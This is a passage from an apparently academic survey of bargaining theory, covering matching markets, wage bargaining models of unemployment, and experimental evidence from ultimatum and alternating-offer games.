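A stable matching creates the largest possible total surplus. This is because everyone's payoffs add up to the surplus the matching creates, and any two potential partners together receive at least as much as they could create as a pair.

But stability only loosely constrains the split. If the strong seller gets a and the strong buyer gets d, stability requires only that a and d each lie between 0 and 100 and that a + d be at least y. With y = 100, the strong seller may get 100 and the strong buyer nothing, or the other way round. With y = 150, each strong trader gets between 50 and 100. As in Edgeworth's theory, ruling out profitable deviations leaves a range of divisions.

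### When everyone gets the two-person split

Elliott and Nava (2019), in *Decentralized bargaining in matching markets*, add a bargaining protocol to a matching market. In each round, a randomly chosen trader decides whom to approach and what split to offer. A pair that agrees leaves the market for good. Traders' behaviour depends only on which traders remain.

If everyone dealt only with their efficient partner, each pair would split its surplus in proportion to the partners' chances of proposing, as in two-person bargaining with a random proposer. Elliott and Nava prove that patient traders have an efficient equilibrium of this kind if these payoffs are strictly stable, and only if they are stable. In the example, if all chances are equal, each trader gets 50. The strong traders then get 100 in total, so the payoffs are stable as long as y does not exceed 100.

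Suppose y is 125. If all four traders expected 50, a strong seller chosen to propose could offer the strong buyer slightly more than 50 and keep almost 75, so the efficient plan fails. This alternative raises the price she gets from the weak buyer only if she sometimes takes it, because the strong buyer can leave the market. If she never took it, the weak buyer could refuse to pay more and wait until the strong buyer had bought from the weak seller. She would then have nobody else to sell to and would settle for 50. A second buyer who stayed in the market could raise her price even if she never sold to him. When she does sell to the strong buyer, the two weak traders are left with nothing.

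In equilibrium, the strong traders approach each other just often enough to be indifferent between their two possible partners. With y = 125, a strong proposer approaches the other strong trader 56 per cent of the time, and the efficient pairs form with probability 0.72. Strong traders expect payoffs of 57.3 and weak traders 32.3. Once y is above about 143, strong proposers always approach each other, and the efficient pairs form only when a weak trader proposes first, which happens half the time. With y = 150, the expected total is 175 instead of 200, and this loss remains even when the traders are patient.

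A different allocation of turns could remove it. With y = 125, the efficient equilibrium returns if each strong trader makes more than five offers for every three from their weak partner, because each strong trader then gets more than 62.5. Giving all sellers more turns than all buyers would not help, since the strong seller would gain at the strong buyer's expense. The turns have to fit the particular market, and a general custom about who makes offers is unlikely to do that.

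Whether traders can choose whom to approach also affects efficiency. In earlier work on networks, Abreu and Manea let chance pick which pair bargains in each round, and found an example in which no equilibrium without memory is efficient, even when players are very patient. Eight people stand in a line, and any two neighbours can share the same surplus. If chance brings the second and third together, they agree, which leaves the first with no one to trade with. An efficient equilibrium would exist if the eight could choose whom to approach. Abreu and Manea also show that efficient equilibria exist under random pairing if behaviour can depend on the past.

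### Why some traders wait

When alternatives can disappear, a trader may also do better by waiting. Suppose a third buyer joins the market with two strong and two weak traders. He can share 10 with a third seller or 8 with the weak seller, and y is high enough that the strong traders always approach each other. If they trade, the weak seller has nobody left but the third buyer, who can then use her as an alternative worth 8. That raises his payoff from the third seller from 5 to 8. The chance of this is even, so he expects 6.5 by waiting and makes no offer until he knows whether the strong traders have traded.

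Elliott and Nava also find markets in which the best pair trades first and the others wait. In one example, the best seller and the best buyer can share 100, and the other seller and buyer can share 10. The best seller could also share 85 with the other buyer, who would accept 5, so she can insist on 80 from the best buyer. This alternative remains available because the other pair wait for the best pair to trade. They expect to trade only with each other, but a tiny chance that the best seller will trade with the other buyer makes waiting worthwhile. With four traders who are equally likely to propose, this pattern can occur only if the other pair's surplus is less than a third of the best pair's. Elliott and Nava compare the pattern with reports that hiring in sport and film sometimes stalls until a star has signed.

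### Testing the mismatch

Agranov and Elliott (2021), in *Commitment and (In)Efficiency*, ran the four-trader market with 176 students. The efficient pairs were worth 20 each and the strong pair 15, 25 or 30 (y = 75, 125 or 150 when the efficient pairs are scaled to 100). In each round, everyone still in the market chose a partner and a split, and the computer carried out one person's offer. After each round, the game had a 1 per cent chance of ending. The students played ten games in changing groups, and the results come from the last five games.

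| Value of the strong pair (y) | Efficient pairs form, predicted | Efficient pairs form, observed | Average payoff, strong | Average payoff, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 125 | 72% | 51% | 59 | 23 |
| 150 | 50% | 30% | 71 | 12 |

Among the solutions that Agranov and Elliott compared, only the equilibrium without memory predicted any mismatch, and the data showed more mismatch than it predicted. The data also support the reasoning behind the prediction, that strong traders have reason to fear losing their alternative. With y = 150, a strong trader who made an efficient deal got 72.5 if the other strong trader was still in the market, but only 50 after the other had left.

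Much of the extra mismatch seems to come from weak traders who insisted on fairness. With y = 150, 68 per cent of weak traders asked for an equal split at least once. Such demands can push the proposer to offer more in a two-person ultimatum game, but here the strong traders matched with each other instead, which made the outcome more unequal.

Two further experiments tested whether the bargaining rules caused the mismatch. In the first, with y = 150, people could make, withdraw and accept offers whenever they liked. In the second, they could back out of an agreement at a small cost. Each change reduced mismatch, but much of it remained, so taking turns was not its only cause.

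### Predictions without a protocol

As Elliott and Nava acknowledge, real bargainers rarely follow any of these protocols, so a prediction that doesn't depend on a protocol would be more useful. There are several candidates, each of which replaces the rules about offers with another assumption.

In *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, Talamàs (2019) assumes that newcomers replace traders who leave, so no alternative ever disappears. Traders choose whom to approach and run a small risk of having to leave before they agree. As this risk vanishes, each type of trader gets the highest payoff that Nash's solution would give them in any partnership where the partner gets at least what they can get in the market. The game he uses to derive this has random proposers, but they do not appear in the result.

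In his example, a chef and a maître d'hôtel create 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître 60, and a cook and a manager 50. Chefs and maîtres can do no better than to split 100 equally, at 50 each. A manager who hires a chef has to leave the chef 50 and keeps 30, more than the 25 from an equal split with a cook. A cook working with a manager must therefore leave the manager 30 and gets 20.

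Stability alone would also allow payoffs of 60 for chefs, 40 for maîtres, 20 for managers and 30 for cooks. Chefs could then justify demanding 60 from maîtres by saying that managers would give them 60, and justify the same demand to managers by pointing to maîtres. Talamàs's condition rules out this circular argument because chefs cannot get 60 from an equal split with anyone. His result seems to apply better to a city with a steady flow of newcomers than to a market where each deal removes someone's only alternative.

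An older idea, the balanced outcome, applies Nash's formula to each pair. Each trader's fallback is the best offer they could get elsewhere if everyone else's payoffs stayed the same. With y = 100, each strong trader then gets 66.7. The other strong trader would need 66.7 to switch, so the fallback is worth 33.3, and adding half of the remaining 66.7 gives 66.7. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2014) shows that traders can reach such outcomes by repeatedly reporting their best alternatives and splitting the difference. In the paper, traders follow this rule mechanically, and nobody leaves until the process is over.

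Rong and Tang (2026) argue in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* that the fallback of 33.3 is not credible. If the strong seller and the weak buyer really broke off, both sellers would compete for the strong buyer, who could take the whole surplus and leave the strong seller with nothing. They require each pair's fallbacks to be what the two partners would get in some stable outcome of the market if they could not trade with each other. With y = 100, all four fallbacks are zero and everyone gets 50. With y = 125, the strong seller's fallback can be anything from 0 to 25, but the whole outcome is stable only if each strong trader gets 62.5.

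The experiment allows a comparison. The table shows what a strong trader gets when the efficient pairs form.

| | y = 125 | y = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Any stable outcome | 25 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Balanced outcome | 75 | 83 |
| Rong and Tang's solution | 62.5 | 75 |
| Elliott and Nava's equilibrium | 55 | 58 |
| Observed by Agranov and Elliott | 56 | 61.5 |

The equilibrium based on a protocol comes closest, as expected, since the students were following that protocol. But the result also reflects the fact that the students' alternatives disappeared as others made deals. Protocol-free solutions leave this out, though it would weaken a strong trader's position under many other rules too. Rong and Tang's solution also leaves some splits open. If both sellers' objects are worth 100 to both buyers, it allows any price from 0 to 100, as long as both sellers get the same price.

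## Wage bargaining and unemployment

Workers and firms both need time to find a partner, so a worker and a firm that meet have a surplus to divide. Economists who study unemployment must therefore make an assumption about what each side gets while they disagree. The two common assumptions lead to very different predictions about how many jobs are lost in a recession.

### The search model

The standard theory comes from a 1994 paper by Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides. Firms pay to advertise vacancies, unemployed people look for work, and the two meet at random. The key variable is θ, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. When θ is high, workers find jobs quickly and firms wait longer for an applicant. Firms keep adding vacancies until the expected cost of filling one equals the profit they expect from the worker. If that profit falls, they advertise fewer vacancies and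 unemployment rises.

The wage follows the Nash solution, with unemployment as the worker's disagreement payoff after a breakdown. The firm's disagreement payoff is zero, because firms add vacancies until another one is worth nothing. Let y be the worker's output per day, z the daily value of not working (benefits plus free time), c the daily cost of a vacancy, and β the worker's share of the surplus. The daily wage is then

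w = z + β(y − z + cθ).

The term cθ reflects labour market conditions. When vacancies are plentiful, a worker who walks away soon finds another job, so she can insist on a higher wage.

Suppose that y is 100, z is 71, c is 43 and β is 0.54, with one vacancy for every two unemployed workers. The wage is about 98.5, which leaves the firm 1.5 a day. Over a job that lasts almost three years, this is enough to cover recruiting costs of roughly nine days' pay. If a job has a 0.14 per cent chance of ending each day and an unemployed worker has a 2.4 per cent chance of finding one, unemployment is 0.14/(0.14 + 2.4), or 5.5 per cent.

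If every worker's output falls permanently to 99, the direct effect lowers the wage by 0.54. Firms then advertise fewer jobs, so other jobs become harder to find and the worker's fallback gets worse, which lowers the wage further. If quadrupling θ doubles a worker's chance of finding a job, the wage settles at 97.5, about 0.97 lower than before. The firm still makes 1.47 a day, so it has little reason to cut recruiting, and unemployment rises only to 5.6 per cent.

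### Shimer's comparison

Shimer (2005), in *The Cyclical Behavior of Equilibrium Unemployment and Vacancies*, found that the standard deviation of the vacancy-unemployment ratio in American data was almost 20 times that of labour productivity, whereas the model predicts that the two should be about equally volatile. In the working paper that preceded the article, Shimer (2003) calculated that the model needed productivity shocks 14 times as large as the real ones to reproduce the observed swings in unemployment.

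That version also shows why the model predicts too little movement in θ. Under weak assumptions, θ is nearly proportional to (y − z)/c. If output is twice the value of not working, an unusually large 5 per cent rise in output increases y − z by 10 per cent, and θ by about as much. In the data, θ has risen to double its trend twice and fallen to half its trend or less five times.

More frequent job losses cannot account for the gap. In the model, they raise unemployment but barely change θ, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, so vacancies rise too. In reality, vacancies fall when unemployment rises.

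Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii proposed keeping the Nash wage and setting z, the value of not working, at 95.5 per cent of output. The gap between output and z is then so small that a slight change in output changes it by a large proportion. But people would then barely prefer working to not working, and their labour supply would respond far more to pay than studies of actual workers find.

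### Delay instead of unemployment

Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, changed the worker's threat instead. A worker who turns down an offer can make a counteroffer, which she prefers to going back to job search. By the outside option principle, unemployment then has no effect on the wage, which depends on how much each side loses while the talks continue.

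They illustrate this with General Motors and the United Auto Workers union. The union builds up a strike fund and the company builds up stocks of cars, because each wants to make a stoppage cheaper for itself. Because neither seriously considers ending the relationship permanently, a law that made it more expensive to permanently dismiss strikers should have no effect on the wage.

In their model, the firm makes the first offer and the two sides then alternate, with a day between offers. During a day of talks, the worker gets z and the firm pays γ, the cost of preparing another offer or of leaving equipment idle. Suppose for now that the talks are as likely to collapse on any day as the job would be to end once it had started. The worker then faces the same risk of unemployment whether or not they have agreed, so this risk drops out of the calculation. On each day, agreement replaces a joint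 payoff of z − γ with one of y. Patient players split the gain equally, so

w = z + ½(y − z + γ) = ½(y + z + γ).

This is Nash's formula with the payoffs during delay as the disagreement payoffs, and θ no longer appears in it. With y at 100, z at 71 and γ at 26, the wage is 98.5, as before. But if output falls to 99, the wage falls only to 98, and the firm's profit falls by a third, from 1.5 to 1. Firms advertise fewer jobs until the daily chance of finding one has also fallen by a third, from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent, and unemployment rises from 5.5 to 8 per cent.

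Both rules give the worker about half the surplus in normal times. They differ when output changes, because a recession makes being unemployed worse but does not change z or γ.

### Hall and Milgrom's estimates

The full model uses values over the whole life of a job. Let P be the present value of the job's output, W that of its wages, U the value of being unemployed, and V the value of the worker's career after this job. With an equal split, the Nash wage is

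W = ½(P + U − V).

Under alternating offers, the wage is approximately

W = ½(P + D − V),

where D stands for the payoffs during delay. In Hall and Milgrom's 2005 draft, D is simply the present value of receiving z + γ for ever. In the later version, talks collapse with a probability of λ a day and the worker then gets U, so D also includes the discounted value of U. If λ were 1, the rule would be the same as Nash's. If λ is small, the state of the labour market has little influence on the wage.

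Hall and Milgrom set z at 0.71 of a worker's output, using evidence on benefits, hours of work and household spending. They chose γ to give average unemployment of 5.5 per cent, which made γ about a quarter of a day's output. They set λ at 0.55 per cent a day, four times the daily probability that an existing job ends. In a typical state of the economy, the firm's opening offer is worth 619.4 days of output over the life of the job, and the worker's counteroffer would be worth 619.8, so it hardly matters who goes first.

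| | Nash, z = 0.71 | Nash, z = 0.93 | Alternating offers, z = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in W when P changes by 1 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Rise in unemployment when P falls by 1% | 4.7% | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Standard deviation of unemployment caused by productivity, in percentage points | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Implied elasticity of labour supply | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The second row gives proportional changes, so a 20 per cent rise takes unemployment from 5.5 to 6.6 per cent. The middle column is Hall and Milgrom's version of Hagedorn and Manovskii's approach.

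Their estimate of the part of American unemployment fluctuations that is associated with productivity is 0.68. The total is 1.50, so no version of the model explains most of the movement in unemployment. They also chose λ so that alternating offers would reproduce the 0.68, so the match is not a test of the theory. The argument for their model is that it needs only plausible values of z and γ, whereas the Nash wage needs an implausible z. The weak point is λ, because the evidence showed only that it is probably no lower than the probability that an existing job ends. A higher λ makes unemployment less volatile, as does a higher recruiting cost. Doubling c cuts the 20.0 per cent in the table to 11.5.

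Competition between employers could also make the wage depend on labour-market conditions again. If a worker could make two firms bid against each other openly, she would get her whole output. Hall and Milgrom think such auctions are uncommon, partly because a firm cannot check what another has offered. If she can switch firms only when it is her turn to make an offer, the wage does not change, just as a seller who can switch buyers only on her own turn gains nothing from a second buyer.

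### Do the costs of delay stay fixed?

In the formula w = ½(y + z + γ), the wage responds weakly to output only because z and γ do not move with output. Wang argues in *A Note on the Unemployment Volatility Puzzle* that if γ is the cost of idle equipment, it should rise and fall with output, because firms invest more when workers are more productive. In American data from 1950 to 2017, capital per employee was 1.77 times as volatile as labour productivity.

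When Wang made γ proportional to output instead of fixed, the simulated volatility of unemployment fell by about 85 per cent. A 1 per cent change in productivity now changed the wage by 0.97 per cent, up from 0.76 per cent. Profits are the small difference between output and the wage, so the larger wage response removed most of their variation. Even if γ moved only half as much as productivity in percentage terms, more than a third of the volatility of unemployment would disappear.

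The loss is smaller when the wage responds less to begin with. In the example where output falls permanently from 100 to 99, a γ proportional to output falls from 26 to 25.74 and the wage falls to 97.9. Unemployment still rises to 7.2 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when γ is fixed. If z also fell by 1 per cent, the wage would too, and unemployment would reach only 5.6 per cent, the same as under the Nash rule. Wang cites evidence from Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Loukas Karabarbounis that z moves strongly with the economy.

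Hall and Milgrom offer a partial answer by also interpreting γ as the cost of working out a counteroffer, which they put at $37 for a worker who produces $160 a day. This cost need not follow investment, but it consists largely of managers' time, which presumably also costs more when the economy is doing well. Alternating offers alone therefore don't make wages rigid. Wage rigidity depends on how the costs of delay, rather than unemployment, vary over the business cycle, and economists have measured those costs much less well.

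### Evidence from Austrian unemployment benefits

The two theories also make different predictions about how higher unemployment benefits affect the wages of people in work. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested this with four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits for people in some earnings bands, by as much as 28 per cent in 1985, and left those in neighbouring bands unaffected. The researchers used social security records to compare how wages then grew in the two groups.

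Austria suits the test because people who resign can claim unemployment benefits after four weeks, so unemployment is a real alternative to staying in a job. In the United States, people who quit are generally not eligible for benefits.

To work out what the Nash wage predicts, Jäger and colleagues needed β. Studies of what happens to pay when a firm becomes more productive suggest that workers get about 10 cents of each extra dollar, so they set β at 0.1. The wage then puts a weight of 0.9 on the worker's fallback. After leaving a job, a typical worker would spend about 10 per cent of the time on benefits and the rest in other jobs, where Nash bargaining would also raise the wage. If x is the increase in the wage per extra dollar of benefits,

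x = 0.9 × (0.104 + 0.896x), which gives x = 0.48.

Most of the 48 cents comes from the higher wages in later jobs. Allowing for time spent out of work without benefits lowers the prediction to 24 cents.

The estimated response was less than 1 cent per dollar, and the preferred specification ruled out anything above 3 cents, even after two years. Raising β lowers the predicted response, but at 0.5, close to the value Hall and Milgrom use, the simpler calculation still predicts about 9 cents. The prediction would match the estimate only if β were near 1, and wages would then absorb nearly all of any change in a firm's productivity, which they do not.

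Jäger and colleagues also looked for groups in which the Nash prediction might hold. Wages did not respond among low-paid workers, people likely to be unemployed for a long time, or people hired out of unemployment. Union agreements, which cover about 95 per cent of Austrian workers, might have hidden a response, but they only set minimum pay. Average wages in manufacturing were more than 20 per cent above the minimum, and the result also held in firms with more flexible pay.

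They conclude that the evidence supports theories in which the value of unemployment has little influence on wages, and they list alternating-offers bargaining among the promising ones. In another of these theories, an employee's fallback is a job offer from a rival firm. But people hired out of unemployment usually have no such offer, so that theory predicts that their wages respond strongly to the value of unemployment.

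Hall and Milgrom's equation also seems to fit this group poorly. They assume that job-seekers have the same z while bargaining as while searching, and z includes benefits, so an extra dollar of benefits should raise a new worker's wage by about 50 cents. The Austrian result fits alternating offers more easily for people who already have a job, since they can't claim benefits while bargaining with their employer. The evidence is therefore strong against unemployment as the disagreement payoff, but it gives weaker support to Hall and Milgrom's account of delay.

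### How many workers bargain?

Some workers may never have the chance to make a counteroffer. In *Evidence on the Incidence of Wage Posting, Wage Bargaining, and On-the-Job Search*, Hall and Krueger (2012) asked a representative sample of American workers how their pay was set when they were hired. A third had bargained before accepting the job. Almost a third had known exactly what it paid when they first met the employer, which suggests that the firm had posted a fixed wage. An earlier version, *Evidence on the Determinants of the Choice between Wage Posting and Wage Bargaining* (Hall and Krueger, 2010), reports that about 40 per cent could have stayed in their previous job, so unemployment was not their next-best alternative.

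A fixed wage is an ultimatum, and a firm that makes every offer and knows a worker's fallback need not pay more than the fallback, as in Diamond's market. But the survey does not show how often firms are in this position. In the alternating-offers model, the worker accepts the first offer, so she would probably tell an interviewer that no bargaining took place. The share of workers who could have made a counteroffer may therefore be larger than the third who reported bargaining. Hall and Milgrom doubt that many firms can commit to ignoring counteroffers.

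### One firm and several workers

Firms usually bargain with more than one worker, and each wage depends on the others. Suppose a firm produces nothing without workers, 60 with one and 100 with two. The workers are identical and would earn nothing elsewhere.

One way to divide the 100 is by Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each party gets the average amount that its arrival adds to output when the firm and the two workers arrive in random order. A worker adds 60 if only the firm is already there, 40 if the firm and the other worker are, and nothing if the firm has not arrived. The first case occurs in one of the six possible orders and the second in two, so each worker gets (60 + 40 + 40)/6, or 23.3. The firm gets the remaining 53.3.

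In 1996, Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel described a game that they believed gave exactly these payoffs. The firm bargains with the workers one at a time by alternating offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the worker leaves for good. If that happens, all earlier agreements lapse and the firm starts again with the remaining workers. Many studies of wages and employment have relied on this result.

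Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, showed that it is wrong. In the example, we can work backwards, assuming that the risk of breakdown is close to zero:

1. If one worker has left, the firm and the other worker split 60 equally, so the firm gets 30.

2. Suppose the firm has agreed to pay the first worker w₁ and is now bargaining with the second. Agreement leaves 100 − w₁ to divide, and after a breakdown the firm would get 30. The gain is 70 − w₁, so the second worker gets half of it, (70 − w₁)/2.

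3. When the firm bargains with the first worker, each extra dollar it pays him therefore lowers the second worker's wage by 50 cents. Its profit is 100 − w₁ − (70 − w₁)/2 = 65 − w₁/2, which exceeds the 30 it would get after a breakdown by 35 − w₁/2.

4. The Nash solution maximises w₁ × (35 − w₁/2), which gives w₁ = 35. The second worker gets 17.5 and the firm 47.5.

The first worker gets twice as much as the second because his raise comes partly out of the second worker's pay. Stole and Zwiebel overlooked this in their proof and assumed that a dollar for any worker costs the firm a dollar. Averaging over who goes first doesn't restore the Shapley values, since the firm gets 47.5 in both orders. With more workers, the surplus is output minus both what the workers could earn elsewhere and what the firm would make with one worker fewer. The first worker gets half of it on top of his outside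 earnings, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. With ten workers, the firm adds only 1/1,024 of this surplus to its profit, compared with 1/11 under the Shapley values.

Brügemann and colleagues restore the claimed result by changing what follows a refusal. In their Rolodex game, named after the rotating card file, each session consists of one offer by the worker and one counteroffer by the firm. A worker who turns down the counteroffer moves to the back of the queue, and the firm turns to the next person. A worker who refuses can therefore expect only what the last worker in the queue gets, whatever his original place. All the workers get the same wage w, where w = (70 − w)/2, so w = 23.3 and the firm gets 53.3. The proof assumes stationary play and immediate agreement. Other games also produce the Shapley values but fit a workplace less well. In Faruk Gul's game, for example,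 workers sometimes buy each other's labour.

The two games also give firms different incentives to hire. Suppose a second worker would add nothing to the output of 60 and each worker could earn 5 elsewhere. A firm with one worker pays 32.5 and keeps 27.5. With two workers and Shapley values, it pays each of them 12.5 and keeps 35. The firm gains from hiring the second worker only because he weakens the first worker's bargaining position, and the 5 he would have produced elsewhere is lost. Stole and Zwiebel had already pointed out this tendency to overhire. Brügemann and colleagues show that it is stronger in the game as Stole and Zwiebel wrote it.

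## What people do in experiments and in real bargaining

According to Güth and Kocher, the economist Werner Güth left a 1977 workshop with 1,000 German marks for experiments and spent some of it testing what happens when one person makes another a single final offer. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze gave each of 21 pairs of people between 4 and 10 marks to divide. Under standard theory, the proposer should offer the smallest coin and the responder should accept it.

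Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, summarise the results. The 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and 7 of them offered half, the most common offer. When the same people played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half, but responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

Many later experiments found the same pattern. In their survey, Güth and Kocher put the typical offer at 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept. They refuse most offers below 20 per cent. Güth and Kocher see these refusals as a bigger problem for theory than the high offers. A proposer may offer half just because they expect the responder to refuse less, and any split can be a Nash equilibrium. But a responder who turns down 2 marks out of 10 gives up money when the refusal can no longer change the offer.

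Proposers can earn more by making generous offers because responders often refuse low ones. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) describes a four-country experiment from 1991 in which American proposers divided 1,000 points. They offered 300 points 15 times, and responders accepted 4 times, so proposers earned an average of 187 points from these offers. One participant in Jerusalem complained to Zamir that he had earned nothing because the other players were too stupid to accept a positive amount. By the last round, the most common offer in each country was also the most profitable one, or close to it: 500 in the United States and Yugoslavia, 400 in Israel, and 400 or 450 in Japan.

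The equal split arises partly because the experimenter provides the money, so neither player has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder, and responders then got about a third of the money.

### Larger stakes and other societies

Responders who refuse an offer of 2 marks might accept one worth a month's pay. Lisa Cameron tested this in Indonesia with sums of up to 200,000 rupiah, which Zamir puts at three months' income. In Falk's summary, 57 per cent of the 37 offers at that level were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, compared with 66 per cent when the sum was a fifth as large. Responders refused about as often as with small sums. When Americans divided $100 instead of $10, the share of offers in this range fell from 83 to 74 per cent, and some responders turned down as much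 as $30. Higher stakes therefore reduce offers only slightly, if at all, although no experiment has used sums as large as the price of a house.

Behaviour in the ultimatum game varies widely between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in small-scale societies, mostly of farmers, herders and foragers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara of Indonesia. Machiguenga responders refused only one offer in 21. Offers averaged 37 per cent among the Tsimané of Bolivia and 38 per cent among the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, but the Tsimané refused none of 70 offers while the Gnau refused 10 of 25. Fear of refusal can't fully explain why Tsimané proposers offered so much, unless they badly misjudged their neighbours.

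### Adding a second round

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton thought that people would follow the theory once they understood the game. In their 1985 experiment, two players had 100 pence to divide. If the responder refused the first offer, the pot shrank to 25 pence and he could make a final offer. He could expect to get nearly all of the 25 pence, so in theory the opener should offer him about that much at the start.

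The most common opening offer was 50, and responders refused 15 per cent of offers. When the responders then played another game as openers, their most common offer was 25. The researchers concluded that a little experience was enough, but Falk lists reasons to doubt this. The instructions told people in capital letters that they would be doing the researchers a favour by maximising their winnings. Swapping roles also made the session fairer, so an opener could feel less guilty about taking 75.

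The predicted split, 75:25, was also fairly mild. Güth and Tietz tested two-round games in which the surplus fell to 10 or to 90 per cent of its original size, so in theory the responder should get about 10 in one game and 90 in the other. Openers offered 24 and 30 on average. When the players swapped roles and opponents and played again, the offers rose to 33 and 41, so experience had moved them towards an equal split.

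Janet Neelin, Hugo Sonnenschein and Matthew Spiegel added games with three and five rounds in 1988. Openers tended to offer roughly what would remain in the second round, however many rounds followed. That offer is right only in the two-round game. Suppose the surplus shrinks from 100 to 50 to 25 over three rounds. The opener makes the last offer and can get 25 there, so the responder can keep only 25 of the 50 in the second round. An opening offer of 25 should therefore be enough, but an opener who looks only one round ahead offers 50.

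Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, gave the two players separate discount factors. In theory, the opener's factor should not affect the offer in their two-round games over $30, because the opener expects nothing from the second round. When both factors were 0.4, offers moved over ten games towards the predicted 40 per cent. When the opener's factor rose to 0.6 and the responder's stayed at 0.4, the prediction was the same, but people offered about half. When the responder's factor was 0.6, the predicted offer was 60 per cent, but most offers stayed below half. The theory therefore did well only where its prediction matched what people usually offer in an ultimatum game.

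Ochs and Roth also found that people refused offers and then proposed splits that gave themselves less, for example turning down 30 and then proposing to take 25. They found the same pattern when they went back to earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Opening offers | Refused | Refusals that asked for less than the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth and colleagues, one round | 42 | 19% | 88% |
| Binmore, Shaked and Sutton | 81 | 15% | 75% |
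| Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

In the one-round game, the figure covers refusals of a positive amount. Confused players who refuse would sometimes ask for more than they were offered and sometimes for less. When most players who refuse ask for less, they probably want something besides money.

### Changing the surplus and the right to a final offer

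In most of these games the surplus shrinks, so agreeing at once is both fair and efficient. Anderhub, Güth and Marchand (2002) separated fairness from efficiency in *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games* by varying how the surplus changed. Their 70 participants bargained over three rounds, and the surplus fell, rose, or reached its highest or lowest point in the middle round. In half the games, a proposer could also declare an offer final in the first or second round. Each person played 48 games with changing partners.

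The table gives the payoffs of the first and second player, in points. The observed figures are averages that include pairs who never agreed.

| Surplus in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Predicted, last offer only is final | Observed | Predicted, any offer can be final | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 19 and 11 | 14.0 and 12.8 | 29 and 1 | 13.8 and 11.7 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 29 and 1 | 14.3 and 12.6 | 9 and 1 | 12.0 and 10.5 |
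| 10, 25, 10 | 10 and 15 | 10.3 and 12.4 | 9 and 1 | 8.8 and 11.2 |
| 25, 10, 25 | 24 and 1 | 11.9 and 10.0 | 24 and 1 | 10.8 and 8.8 |

In one game, the surplus grows from 10 to 30 points and any offer can be final. The first player should expect the second to issue an ultimatum in round 2, so she should issue her own in round 1 and take 9 of the 10 points. First players did this in only 2 per cent of games. In 144 of 210 games, the pair waited for the 30 points and agreed on how to split them, with slightly more going to whoever made that offer. Waiting takes some trust, because the first player lets the second demand 19 of the 20 points in a final offer in round 2, and the second then lets the first demand 29 of the 30 in round 3.

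Proposers used the right to make an offer final mainly when the surplus was largest, and they didn't ask for much more when they used it. Its main effect was to waste money, because refusing a final offer ended the bargaining without a deal. Pairs failed to agree in 147 of 840 games with early final offers and in 55 of 840 without them.

### Repeated offers with and without a deadline

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, reversed the ultimatum game. The proposer offers the responder some of 25 tokens and, after a refusal, can either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, leaving both with nothing. The proposer must always keep at least one token. A proposer who cares only about money would rather raise the offer than end the game, so a responder who knows this refuses every offer below 24. A deadline reverses the prediction, because the proposer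 can wait until the last second and offer one token.

In an earlier case of repeated offers, the seller took the whole surplus because the buyer lost by waiting. Here nobody loses by waiting, and the ban on repeating an offer weakens the proposer.

The 96 participants in the one-responder games played 25 times each. Responders got an average of 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with three minutes to agree, and 10.5 with one minute. In other sessions, the proposer could give up on one responder and turn to another. Responders then got 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a deadline. In the last five games with a deadline, they got 7.1, or 28 per cent of the tokens being divided.

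We can now compare the predicted and observed effects of a rule change on the split, measured in points out of 100.

| Change in the rules | Who should gain | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-round surplus of 90 instead of 10 (Güth and Tietz) | Responder | 80 | 6, then 8 with experience |
| First offer can be final, surplus 30, 20, 10 (Anderhub and colleagues) | Proposer | 33 | 1 |
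| Three-minute deadline, one responder (Gneezy and colleagues) | Proposer | 92 | 7 |
| Second responder, no deadline (Gneezy and colleagues) | Proposer | 4 | 11 |

The splits always moved in the predicted direction, but usually by less than a tenth of the predicted amount. The last row is the exception. Adding a second responder should hardly matter here, but it cost the first responder more than a deadline did.

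### When people do reach extreme splits

Competition among proposers can lead them to offer nearly the whole surplus. In a variant of the four-country experiment, which Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir published in 1991, nine proposers made simultaneous offers to one responder, who could accept or refuse the best. If the responder refused, all ten got nothing. Theory predicts that the responder gets practically everything, as a seller does when two buyers bid for one object. Falk reports that in a similar experiment offers averaged $8.90 out of $10 at the start and quickly rose to the predicted level. Zamir reports that the responder got practically everything in every session in all four countries, although the participants came from the same student populations that offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ordinary game.

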